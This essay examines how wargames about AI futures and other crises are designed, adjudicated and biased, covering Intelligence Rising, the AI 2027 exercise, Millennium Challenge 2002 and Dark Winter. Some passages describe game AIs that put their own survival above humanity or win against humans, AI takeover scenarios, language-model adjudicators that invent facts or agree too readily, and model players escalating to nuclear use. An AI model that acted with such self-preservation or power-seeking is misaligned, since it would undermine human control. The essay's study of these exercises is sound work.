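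By 2026, some organisers were using language models to help with adjudication or to do all of it. The Army War College tried this in a few seminars during the 2026 academic year, in a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covered a six-month crisis, the second two months of war, and the third 72 hours of fighting.

In each turn, the student teams submitted written plans, usually five to ten pages long. The instructors discussed the main results and gave the plans to a language model along with course material and the scenario book. They asked it to find where the plans conflicted, recommend an outcome and write a timeline of events. For large battles, the instructors decided who won and the model only estimated the losses. In one report, a landing in southern Taiwan failed and China lost about 70% of two amphibious brigades.

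The instructors had not told the model how to judge the plans. It based its recommendations on how the plans balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and how they dealt with allies. War Room notes that these criteria generally match the college's curriculum, which the instructors had uploaded. A student might therefore have done badly just for disagreeing with the course.

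The model sometimes invented facts, so an instructor had to check every report. Instructors also changed some outcomes to make students practise particular tasks, such as recovering a disabled ship. That is reasonable in a training game, although it makes the game more scripted. War Room calls the results "universally positive", but people at the college wrote the article, and it doesn't compare the results with those of seminars that used only human adjudicators.

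Other organisers leave more to the model. *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?*, in Wargaming Weekly, is a player's account of a zombie-outbreak game run on a platform called Providence. The player, who represented the United States, announced a $3 trillion stimulus for states that accepted federal authority, and in the same action sent the president on a popular podcast. He also proposed a joint task force to a group of Southeast Asian countries. The next turn opened with 14 headlines, which a human facilitator could hardly have written during a coffee break. One reported trouble for the stimulus, and another that the task force had gone ahead.

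The player then made nearly the same offer to the African Union, and that succeeded too. Both organisations could plausibly have accepted in reality, but the offers may also have succeeded because language models tend to be agreeable. One game is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If a model accepts every well-written proposal, the game rewards players for how well they write.

In a game for a Contrary Research retreat, set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, an AI game master handles everything. Five teams each submit one to three secret actions per round, and the model works out the combined result without dice. If an action fails, players cannot easily tell whether it was a bad idea, it was unlucky or the model failed to account for it. *Rehearsing the Future*, an essay by the makers of another AI-powered exercise, questions whether AI should do the scoring at all.

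One advantage of a language model over a human adjudicator, who would remember earlier rulings, is that the designer can rerun the same turn. The designer can submit identical orders 20 times to see how much the result varies, or swap the names of the American and Chinese teams to check for favouritism. The designer can also change one decision and compare what follows, which is the test for unscripted play.

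### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising started as free role-play and gained rules over time. Avin and colleagues wanted to explore specific questions, such as how a government and its leading AI company treat each other as the technology advances. So they fixed the organisations and wrote rules for research, but left most other actions open.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, introduces a version with four teams: the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. A game has four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each.

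In every round, each team takes two actions and can keep at most one of them secret. For example, a team might publicly propose a treaty while secretly preparing a cyberattack on the company the treaty would restrain. The slides include some suggested uses for each kind of power, but players can propose anything their organisation could plausibly do.

The game tracks each team's hard power (military force), soft power (influence over laws and opinion), cyber power (used for both hacking and defence), budget, and units of AI talent, which represent researchers. It also keeps one score for the whole world, global stability, which reflects side effects of AI such as unrest.

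Besides its two actions, a team must assign all its talent to research or to development every round. Research follows a technology tree, in which a team must complete earlier technologies before it can start later ones. For example, a general language model gives a team one extra unit of talent and lets it develop a text-completion product, which adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda, which adds one to soft power. How quickly a team can advance through the tree depends partly on the designers' assumptions about AI progress.

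A team wins if one of its powers is at least three points higher than anyone else's and stays there for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops a transformative technology, which means either AGI or a wide collection of specialised AI services that together can do as much. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero or if someone develops such a technology without enough safety measures.

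The facilitator resolves actions with six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it assigned to a project. Each die fails two times in three, so the chance of at least one success with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ.

| Dice | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, or 33% |
| 2 | 5/9, or 56% |
| 3 | 19/27, or 70% |

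The second die adds 22 percentage points and the third adds only 15, so a team gains less from each researcher it adds to a project. The slides do not state how many successes an action needs. If a difficult project needs two successes rather than one, a team with three dice has a 26% chance instead of 70%.

One online game shows how much players can change the course of play. The American team spent several turns negotiating an agreement under which the United States and China would stop their companies from making AI more capable. Meanwhile, China's player secretly built up cyber power and came close to winning. To prevent a Chinese win, the American team agreed to ignore it if Alphabet researched cyber weapons. Alphabet's player instead openly researched human-level decision making, a step towards AGI.

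China responded with a military attack on Alphabet's headquarters and a cyberattack on its servers. The American players had already used both their actions, and one of them recalled spending two minutes pulling his hair out. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, so it rolled a single die with at most a 33% chance of success, and failed. China went on to dominate the world and later deployed advanced AI safely, an outcome the facilitator decided by rolling a ten-sided die.

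This game passes the test for unscripted play. If Alphabet had kept its research secret, China would have had no public excuse to attack, and the game might well have ended differently. But Alphabet's player had wanted to keep the research secret and did not understand how secret actions worked. The facilitator said afterwards that a die roll should have decided whether the research stayed secret, but that the move had surprised him. Part of the ending therefore came from a misunderstanding of the rules and is not evidence of how a real company would behave. A practice turn with one secret action would probably have prevented it.

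The rules also allowed players to reach an agreement but not to win together, which gave them no reason to prefer an agreement to winning alone. The American player who recalled those two minutes had pursued the agreement only out of personal preference, so he wanted a version in which cooperation could count as a victory.

### The AI 2027 exercise and The Endgame

The AI Futures Project's exercise has fewer rules and lets the facilitator decide more of what happens in the world. *AI 2027*, the scenario behind it, has two written endings, but players can reach others. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* briefly describes the exercise as people going through a scenario like *AI 2027* in roles such as the American president, China or the head of an AI company. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers to run the exercise for other groups or let them run it themselves.

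One of those groups, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, invites players to a session in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. The scenario opens in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator plays "Reality" (the rest of the world), rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. Players should do what their organisation would realistically do, because the group wants to reach the most plausible future possible.

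In the exercise Steven Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AIs are a role for players, whereas in Intelligence Rising the teams build them. Adler played the AI in a group of about a dozen and began by rolling dice to determine its values. He got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. The organisers had decided how likely each set of values was, but not whether the AI would be dangerous.

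In Adler's game, the organisers fixed the pace of AI progress to match *AI 2027*, and the players decided how to respond. Fixing the pace works well for questions such as "What would the president do if AI improved this quickly?" It is less suited to exploring whether anyone could slow AI down, unless the facilitator is willing to depart from the forecast when the players agree on a pause.

At least one version of the exercise does allow a pause. In a variant called Plan A, the American government is competent and very worried about AI, and it leads an international agreement to stop. In another, called Optimal China, the Chinese government is competent and worried instead. A participant who played both reported that humans won easily in Plan A and AIs won easily in Optimal China, where China had less computing power and influence to bargain with and the game began only about nine months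 before superintelligence. One game of each is little evidence about the real world, but the results suggest how much organisers can shape the ending by fixing one government's attitude, even though players make every later decision.

The Endgame, by the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, left still more to the facilitator. About 40 people tried it in Berkeley in early 2026, before he presented it to AI executives at a conference. Over three rounds, teams played AI companies, governments, investors ("Capital"), the public and the AI. They did not have to track money, computing power or other resources, so the OpenAI team could release a new model just by announcing it.

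One participant, a game designer, found it hard to tell what the facilitator would allow. For example, the designer did not know whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert as a single action, whether it could do something else in the same turn, or what would happen if two teams' plans conflicted. Players were also unsure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or people misusing a powerful model. The team playing the public had little to do for two rounds, then attempted something like a coup against the American government. The game ended without settling whether it had worked.

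Players had plenty of freedom in The Endgame, but they could hardly plan because they could not predict which actions would work. Phoenix kept the rules light because he had to teach the game quickly to busy people. A short list of rules could have solved much of the problem without slowing play. For example, each team could have had two actions per round, a large construction project could have taken two rounds, and the facilitator could have rolled a die when plans conflicted.

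One person who played both The Endgame and an AI Futures Project game thought they had learned about as much from 90 minutes of the first as from more than six hours of the second. In both, they wished they could trust the game world to respond accurately to creative plans, instead of depending on a busy facilitator's quick rulings. The AI Futures Project hopes to build an online version where language models play the other characters and no human facilitator is needed. That would remove the time pressure, but players would then have to trust the model's rulings.

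### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about scripting is over Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise the US Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002. It cost about $250 million, involved some 13,500 people, and combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres. The Blue side represented American forces and tried out new ideas about fast, networked warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the Red side, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. Before the exercise began, General William Kernan, who headed the command, told reporters that it was free play and that Red could win.

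Blue sent Red an ultimatum. Van Riper assumed that an attack was coming and struck first. He expected Blue to listen to his radio traffic, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He fired more cruise missiles than the American fleet could stop and followed them with swarms of small boats. Within minutes, he had sunk an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships in the simulation.

The controllers put the fleet back and continued the game. They then made Red place air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them, and did not let it fire on aircraft that were bringing in troops. They also refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons. He gave up command when he found that his staff were getting instructions that contradicted his own, and Blue went on to win.

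Van Riper complained that the organisers had scripted the exercise to make the new ideas look successful, and warned that American troops might later rely on ideas that had never been properly tested. Joint Forces Command eventually acknowledged in its own report that the limits on Red had led to a scripted ending and a Blue victory.

The organisers replied that the exercise had other aims. If the fleet had stayed sunk, many of the thousands of people who had come to train would have had nothing to do for almost two weeks. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was better to revive the forces that had been killed and learn from the remaining days. The live troops were available only on certain dates, so a parachute landing had to happen on schedule whether or not Red could have stopped it. Kernan maintained that the point was to try out ideas,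 not to win.

Bringing back the fleet was sensible because the controllers already had a record of how Blue lost, and another two weeks of play could teach people something else. The restrictions on Red are much harder to defend as part of a test. Paratroopers learn from practising a landing even if nobody may shoot at them, but that is no evidence that the landing would succeed in war. The organisers could have announced after the first defeat that Red would follow a script from then on, and reported the scripted part only as training. They had even more reason to do this because they had promised free play.

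The same thing can happen on a small scale in an AI tabletop exercise. Suppose the organisers have planned five turns about a dangerous model, and the company's players agree to shut it down in the first. A facilitator who wants to keep to the plan might invent an engineer who secretly keeps the model running. It would be more honest to record that the players ended the crisis in one turn, ask them what made that possible, and then restart from a world in which the company refused.

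## Balance and persuasion

A losing player may call a wargame unbalanced because the other side had a better chance of winning, a sceptic because it treats their opinion unfairly, and an expert because it represents the world inaccurately. The designer has to find out which problem a critic means, because fixing one can make another worse.

Suppose a game gives the American and Chinese teams the same number of advanced chips so that both have an equal chance of winning. If the United States really has several times as many, the game is unrealistic, and correcting the numbers would make the chances unequal. Board game players would object to that, but a ministry that wants to know what the weaker side would do does not need the teams to have equal chances.

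Suppose the chip numbers are right and the teams have equal chances of winning, but everybody loses if anyone builds AGI before completing a list of safety research. This game is still biased against the view that ordinary engineering will keep AGI safe, because that view can never turn out to be correct in play. A designer could instead roll a die before play to decide whether AGI is easy or hard to control. That game would be fair to both views even if the American team won nine times out of ten.

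Experts disagree about how hard AGI will be to control, so a designer who tries to be realistic about it will end up relying on their own opinion. A sensible rule is to follow the evidence where it is good, and otherwise to give every serious view some chance of proving true in the game. The chances don't have to be equal. If only one expert in fifty expects something to happen, a game in which it happens half the time is unfair to the rest.

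### Where the designer's opinion enters

Gruetzemacher and colleagues have been unusually open about their influence on their game, Intelligence Rising. They intend it both to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of the catastrophic and existential risks of advanced AI. (An existential risk threatens humanity's survival or its whole future.) These purposes can conflict. If several games in a row end with the risks looking small, that is a useful finding for exploration, but a designer who wants to raise awareness will be tempted to change the rules.

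A wargame's premise already reflects an opinion about how AI will develop. Intelligence Rising starts in conditions that resemble a race between governments and companies. Players may agree to stop racing, but the game offers little to someone who expects AI to disappoint its investors and the race to lose momentum.

The speed of AI progress is also a matter of opinion. The designers made progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, the dates by which they thought each development was as likely as not to have happened. They wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than the players had assumed. They also chose a short timeline for a practical reason, because international politics would still look familiar at the end of it. They say they did not intend to convince anyone that the game's timeline was accurate.

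Gruetzemacher and colleagues now think the faster pace proved more accurate than their own estimates. This is plausible because, as they note, experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament underestimated AI's performance on every benchmark question that came due in 2024 or 2025. But the designers are judging their own game, and an outsider's comparison of its technology tree with real events would be better evidence. The later success also doesn't justify the original choice, because they thought this pace less likely than not when they chose it, and would have misled several hundred players if progress had slowed.

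The choice of actors can leave out whole theories of how the future will go. The designers tried other kinds of teams in early versions of the game, but kept to powerful states and large companies because teams that neither developed advanced AI nor governed its developers had few actions available and rarely affected the outcome. Such actors may have as little influence in the real world, but in the game the facilitators decided what they could achieve. The designers admit that the lack of start-up teams is an important omission. The game's companies are giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appear only as sudden shocks, although they went on to build many of the best AI products.

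Victory conditions set players' goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is usually another's loss, and they say that deception is to be expected in such a game. A team can win by gaining a large lead in military or cyber power, so teams seek power partly because the rules reward it.

The odds and special rules can determine a finding before anyone plays. The designers built Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments act early. Their lessons for policymakers include the finding that governments usually fall behind. The players did fail to act early, but the designers chose the consequences. Similarly, an American team that wants to nationalise an AI company may have to pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or the courts. The finding that nationalisation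 is easier in China is probably correct, but the game is not independent evidence for it.

Most games of Intelligence Rising end with a dice roll that decides whether advanced AI is safe, and a good treaty usually doesn't remove the need to roll. The designers write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice. Few people would disagree, but the roll represents the designers' own uncertainty about AI safety, and a designer confident that AI would be safe would not have included it.

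Facilitators also introduce their own opinions when they make rulings during play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that, because they both designed and ran the game, they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They also disagreed on how to decide whether an advanced AI was safe. Even a neutral question can influence players. Under one optional rule, the facilitator secretly asks each party to a treaty whether it will comply or try to cheat, which may suggest cheating to a team that had not considered it.

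The choice of players matters because people bring their own opinions to the game. All five conference games that the designers reviewed took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care a lot about AI risk. Other groups heard of the game by word of mouth. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and no in-person game took place in China. In almost every game, somebody championed AI safety, and the designers accept that this may reflect the players' own views.

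The facilitator can still influence what players learn by choosing the debrief questions. Asking "When did the race become dangerous?" assumes that it did, while asking "Which decision mattered most?" lets a player answer that the race produced a cure for cancer. The designers say the game can change players' beliefs a great deal, but they base this on their impressions during and just after play. Players who enjoyed the game may well say what they think the designers want to hear.

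### What a stated objective can do

An experiment with AI players suggests how much can depend on the goals a designer hands out. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. Language models played both sides. (NATO's definition would make this a simulation, but the experimenters argue that a game without human players can still be a wargame.)

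In the first version, the models set their own goals. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the experimenters gave Red new tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The models again resolved the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the experimenters told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon in use.

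Other researchers had reported much more escalation. Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the texts that models learn from, which contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. The new experiment suggests that the objective might be responsible instead.

The experimenters ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they do not know which difference mattered. Their models had no set goals in the first two versions, and they could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu.

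People may also react to an objective differently than language models do. Still, a designer who tells the Chinese team to "overtake the United States" should expect a race and not report it as a finding. It would be better to list several things a real government wants, such as staying in power, avoiding war and keeping the economy growing, and let the players decide which to sacrifice. To find out how much an objective matters, a designer can give it to half the groups and compare them with the rest.

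### The argument that every such game is persuasion

If opinions enter a game in so many places, a game with intended effects may be just a clever way to persuade people. The main idea behind this objection comes from Ian Bogost, who designs and studies video games. In his book *Persuasive Games* (2007), he argues that designers can make claims about the world through rules, much as writers do through words. He calls this "procedural rhetoric".

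One of his examples is *The McDonald's Videogame*, a satire in which the player runs a fast-food company from the cattle pasture to the boardroom. Players struggle to make money without resorting to measures like clearing rainforest or bribing officials. Those who try to run an honest business watch it fail and can conclude, without being told, that the industry is corrupt, but the business fails under rules that the designers wrote.

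Applied to wargames, the argument goes like this:

1. The rules and rulings of a game determine which decisions succeed.
2. They therefore express a claim about how the world works.
3. Players absorb this claim by acting on it, and may trust it more than a lecture because it feels like their own discovery.
4. A designer with an intended effect chooses rules that are likely to produce it.
5. Arranging an experience in order to change what people think, feel or do is persuasion.
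6. Every game with intended effects is therefore persuasion.

The first two steps are hard to deny. They hold even for a game without written rules, where the claim comes from the facilitator's beliefs. The third is plausible, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many players objected to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to control what happens next. The designers wondered whether these players were being realistic or just had trouble imagining something so extreme. The fourth is true of any competent designer.

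The fifth step uses "persuasion" very broadly. In that sense, a driving instructor who has a pupil brake hard on ice is persuading the pupil that ice is slippery. Most people who worry about persuasive games have a narrower concern, that the designer will decide what players should conclude and arrange the game so that they do. Prompting players to reflect is different, because players who reflect on the same experience can still disagree about policy.

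This reply has weaknesses, because a designer who leaves every conclusion open still chooses the subject. Officials who spend an afternoon on escaped AI agents, rather than on unemployment or the power of a few companies, may go home thinking that escaped agents are the main problem. No rule can correct this, because every game needs a subject, but the sponsor can at least explain why the game focuses on this subject rather than another.

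More seriously, a game's rules can build in a conclusion that nobody states, such as that haste is dangerous, even if the facilitator sincerely invites players to make up their own minds. The designer's good intentions don't prevent this, so someone has to check whether and how players' opinions change.

Suppose the designer runs the game with six groups and asks players before and after how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. If the game only makes people think harder, some groups should become more worried and others less. If each group were equally likely to move either way, all six would move in the same direction only one time in 32. If all six do, the players may have learned something true, so the result doesn't prove that the game is manipulative. But the designer should then be able to say what they learned and support it with evidence from outside the game.

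A game with intended effects always directs people's attention, and in that broad sense it persuades, but it doesn't have to settle what they conclude. The fast timeline in Intelligence Rising falls somewhere between directing attention and settling conclusions. The designers used it to teach that progress might be faster than players expected, which is a modest lesson that leaves a lot open, but they themselves thought the timeline was too fast. A facilitator could largely fix this by telling players so in the debrief.

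### Dark Winter

Dark Winter, the 2001 smallpox game in which Sam Nunn played the president, is a difficult case because its main warning was probably right. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies and another institute designed it. According to Lakoff's *Unprepared*, specialists in biological attacks had been warning officials for years without making them feel much urgency. The designers wanted to make senior national security experts more aware of the threat and to "catalyze actions" against it. One designer, Tara O'Toole, had publicly criticised the country's preparations.

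In the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the players sat through three meetings of the National Security Council that covered about two weeks. The script included briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and television news clips. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* (Barrett, 2006) describes how the story developed. Attackers had secretly released smallpox in three shopping malls. At the first meeting there were about 50 known or suspected cases, and the players decided to isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them (ring vaccination). By the third meeting there were 16,000 reported cases and at least a thousand deaths, and the country had run out of vaccine. Briefers told the players to expect 30,000 infections in the second generation (the people infected by the first victims), and each later generation to be ten times as large as the one before.

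The designers assumed that the attack infected 3,000 people and that each patient would infect ten others, which makes 30,000 further infections. If each patient infected only one other person, there would be 3,000.

| Generation | If each patient infects 10 people | If each patient infects 3 people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Second | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Third | 300,000 | 27,000 |
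| Fourth | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |

The designers looked at 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and based the rate on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. Lakoff writes that they chose this outbreak because its rate would produce a growing crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. The outbreak was also unusual. Barrett points out that 71% of the cases were in Kosovo, which had 5% of Yugoslavia's population, poor health services and many unvaccinated people.

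Critics soon disputed the figure. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, J. Michael Lane, a former director of the American smallpox eradication programme, said that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. He also thought it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) assumed that each patient infected three people, and called even that rate notably higher than most historical averages. In its model, built mainly at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, this rate was the most important number. Without intervention, doubling it increased the total cases after a year more than a hundredfold.

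The designers' side also had evidence. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the organisers' own account, states that European patients could each infect 10 to 20 others, and that no outbreak had struck a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as today's. Supporters of mass vaccination also cited a German hospital where, in 1970, one coughing patient led to 19 other cases, including someone who had walked into the lobby by mistake and left again.

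These outbreaks show that smallpox can sometimes spread very quickly, but Dark Winter assumed it would keep doing so generation after generation. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, finds an average close to 3. The other estimates it discusses range from 3.5 to 6.9, well below 10. It also warns against using any single number, because outbreaks differed so much.

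Some of Dark Winter's lessons would hold even with a lower transmission rate. The game assumed that the country had 12 million doses of vaccine. Meltzer and colleagues assumed that each case infected 3 others and that only 100 people were infected at first, and they still recommended a stockpile of 40 million doses, so the country did need more. The players also argued about whether the president or the governors should control the National Guard, a question worth settling before any epidemic.

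The game was much less fair on the question of how to stop an outbreak. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers in advance and, after an attack, only people who had been in contact with a patient. The American government planned to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people in advance, a plan based partly on mock scenarios and models, according to Scientific American. The players in Dark Winter started with something like Lane's approach, and it failed, but according to Lakoff, no decision open to them would have prevented disaster. In the model by Meltzer and colleagues, by contrast, an outbreak stopped within a year if officials isolated a quarter of the visibly sick each day and vaccination cut transmission by a third. Dark Winter assumed an answer to a question on which experts seriously disagreed, and Barrett notes that the players did not know what the assumptions were.

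Barrett also gives the best defence of the design. Emergency planners have good reason to prepare for the worst case, and a real National Security Council would not spend time on a history of smallpox during an attack. He still thinks the briefings should have covered earlier outbreaks that officials had contained quickly, because that knowledge would save time in a real attack. He also objects to the strong hints that Iraq was responsible, which gave the exercise a political agenda.

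A worst-case scenario does the most harm when people hear about it later without being told it was a worst case. The organisers showed a video of the game to a congressional committee. The chairman told them he had asked his staff how officials finally controlled the epidemic, and learned that they never did. He could easily have taken this as a finding of the game.

The organisers of Atlantic Storm, a smallpox game for leaders from both sides of the Atlantic in January 2005, were more careful. They assumed that each patient in the first generation infected three others, but that each patient in the second infected only 0.25 on average, because vaccination and other measures would have begun to work (Center for Health Security, 2022). With Dark Winter's 3,000 initial infections, these rates would lead to 2,250 infections in the third generation instead of 300,000. *Assumptions* (Center for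 Biosecurity, 2005), a document given to observers, states that the organisers had to fix the spread of the disease beforehand to make a closing video, and that the players might have chosen differently. The ending was still scripted, but anyone who read the document knew that.

### In defence of open persuasion

Some games should probably persuade, as long as they do so openly. Years of warnings about biological attacks had achieved little before the Dark Winter game, and letters containing anthrax arrived only months after it. A more cautious game might have been fairer but left the officials as unconcerned as before. If a danger is real and the people responsible are ignoring it, giving every opinion equal weight may not help them.

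There may also be no neutral game. A game in which AI progresses slowly suggests to players that they have plenty of time, which is as much an opinion as the view that they have little. Many people consider a slow timeline neutral because it resembles the past. An advocate who says "we think this is dangerous, and we built a game to show you why" may be more honest than a designer who claims to have no opinion but still chooses the game's odds.

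A campaign group is entitled to run a game designed to persuade, just as it can publish a pamphlet. People who disagree can build their own games. For example, an industry group could design one in which a hasty treaty delays a vaccine. Officials who played both games would learn more than if they played only one.

Players who have twenty minutes to respond to a national crisis can't stop to check the game's claims, as they could with a pamphlet. The invitation should therefore say what the organisers believe, especially if officials are attending as part of their job, and the debrief should list the game's assumptions. The organisers also can't use the players' reactions as evidence for those beliefs. If a charity invites officials to experience the dangers of an AI race, for example, it can't later report that officials found the race dangerous as if they had reached that view independently.

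### Checks, and what they cost

The easiest check is to disclose who paid for the game and what its designers assumed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name their funders, the Long Term Future Fund and an individual donor, and say that facilitators could earn a fixed fee for games with paying clients. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank that helped to organise Dark Winter, published *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*. The article says it is not always clear who funds a wargame, which makes readers doubt the findings. It also recommends using more AI in wargames, and discloses at the end that one of its three authors works for the AI company Scale AI.

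Disclosing the game's assumptions takes a page of writing, but it can spoil a surprise. If players learn beforehand that the rogue AI is really a criminal gang, there is no point in asking them to work out who is attacking. The designer can put such assumptions in a sealed envelope and open it in the debrief. Disclosure helps players notice a bias but doesn't remove it, and players who are enjoying themselves may not look for it very hard.

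A review by a sceptic can remove some biases before play. *Wargaming for Security Analysis* recommends a "red-team reviewer", whose job is to attack the design, as a remedy for games built to prove that a preferred plan works. For an AI game, it makes sense to ask both someone who thinks AGI is many decades away and someone who thinks no treaty could stop it. Each should get the rules, the odds and the planned debrief questions, and say which results they would refuse to accept. The review takes a few days and may require a fee. A greater difficulty is that a good sceptic may object to the feature the sponsor likes best. Because a designer can always find a mild sceptic who approves everything, the report on the game should list the objections the designer rejected.

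Changing the facilitator shows how much of a result comes from one person's rulings, but only if the facilitators think differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the three who ran their 43 games were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and regularly shared lessons. New facilitators came from the existing ones' professional networks. An outsider would be a better test but would need training, and if the game then went differently, the cause may be inexperience. A quicker method, which takes about an hour, is to give five people with different opinions the same written orders for one turn and ask each to rule on them separately. Large differences between their rulings show where the game needs a clearer rule.

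Running the game under opposing premises is the most informative check, but it also takes the most resources. CSIS observes that designers tend to select the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy, until every scenario leads to war, and it recommends a series of games with different starting conditions. A designer of an AI game could combine fast or slow progress with AI that is easy or hard to control. That makes four sessions. With 12 players in each, the designer needs 48 people, because anyone who played twice would already know the crisis. If all four groups ask for the same emergency powers, the request doesn't seem to depend on the disputed premises. If only the group with fast progress and hard-to-control AI asks for them, the report has to include that fact.

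Few sponsors can afford to run a wargame many times. CSIS estimates that a typical analytical wargame for the American government costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. An AI tabletop exercise costs far less, but its players are just as hard to recruit. AI players could help because they can complete hundreds of runs in a few hours. However, the War on the Rocks experimenters warn that every run of a model has the same biases. They compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer. Designers can still use AI runs to see which premises seem to matter, then focus the human sessions on those.

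Finally, the designer should check that the game can end in a way that would disappoint the sponsor. If a charity that worries about AI risk pays for the game, there should be a believable path on which a company releases its system early and nothing terrible happens. If an AI company pays, the company's safety team should sometimes fail in the game. Participants may still never see such an ending. If it has a 10% chance of occurring in each session, there is only a 41% chance of seeing it at least once in five sessions, and most groups play only once. The facilitator should therefore describe the other possible endings in the debrief, with the odds that the designer gave them.

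A sponsor may pay for a wargame that leaves officials less worried about AI than when they arrived. At the scoping meeting, the designer should ask whether the sponsor would still publish the report if this happened. If not, the sponsor should run an openly persuasive game instead and state that purpose in the invitation.

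## What the games have shown and how far to trust it

People who run AI wargames tend to claim that the games change players and teach us something about the future. To check these claims, researchers have to compare what players believe and do before and after a game, and what happened in games with what later happened in the world.

A game can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Perla and McGrady think games affect people strongly because players create part of the story, but players can also help create a false one. For example, the epidemic that shook the officials in Dark Winter spread much faster than most smallpox experts thought likely. A dull game might correctly predict what a government will do but have no effect on its players.

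### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues make both claims in their review of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and filled almost 200 hours. Shahar Avin ran 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. (They ran some games together, so the numbers add up to more than 43.)

The review is based on what these three facilitators remembered. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games, gave each of them the report forms from their own games. Each then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and kinds of behaviour recurred, and how running the games had changed the facilitator's own views. They then met to group and discuss their answers.

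Writing the lists separately was sensible because it stopped one facilitator from setting the others' answers. But the facilitators had report forms for only 17 games. They had also written client reports for about a quarter of the games. They had to rely on memory for the rest, some of which were almost four years old. Most findings therefore use words like "often" or "in quite a few games" instead of counts.

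The players were unusual too. In at least ten games, most worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. The hosts included think tanks, university courses, student groups, two insurance companies and four AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the players' knowledge made the games more realistic. That is probably true, but with this background, many of the players had probably read the same books and articles about how an AI race would go.

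### Patterns and where they may come from

Some patterns follow so closely from the rules that players could hardly have avoided them. Global stability typically fell from its starting value of 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The designers decided how many new problems more advanced AI would bring and gave each government only two actions per turn to deal with them and everything else, so players had to choose which problems to neglect.

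Elections are a less obvious case. The American team faces one every two turns, or four years in the story, and a die roll adjusted for the state of the country decides the result. The facilitators found that elections distracted the American team, and that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted agreements with other countries. China seemed steadier and more careful about safety, but its team has no elections to distract it. The facilitators also noticed that even American players were bad at switching between presidents of different parties. The finding therefore comes partly from the game's rules and partly from players' opinions of politicians they may not have voted for.

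The facilitators introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the two usually behaved as one. Their players often sat at the same table and planned their actions together. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. Their behaviour is good evidence of what Westerners interested in AI believe about China, but much weaker evidence about China itself.

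In many games, more than one team reached the most advanced AI in the final turn. Each team then rolled separately to find out whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 49% with two teams and 34% with three. The danger grows this quickly because the rolls are independent. If safety mostly depends on how hard AI is to control, which would be the same for everybody, the systems would tend to be safe or unsafe together. If it depended entirely on that, the chance that all of them are safe would stay at 70% however many teams there were.

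In quite a few games, the side that was falling behind attacked the leader before it could finish. The facilitators explain that, without a treaty protecting its independence, a state may see a rival's advanced AI as a threat to its existence. A diplomat could assess that argument without knowing anything about the game. But the players also had a motive that real governments lack, because a facilitator declares a winner and a team that lets the leader finish safely loses.

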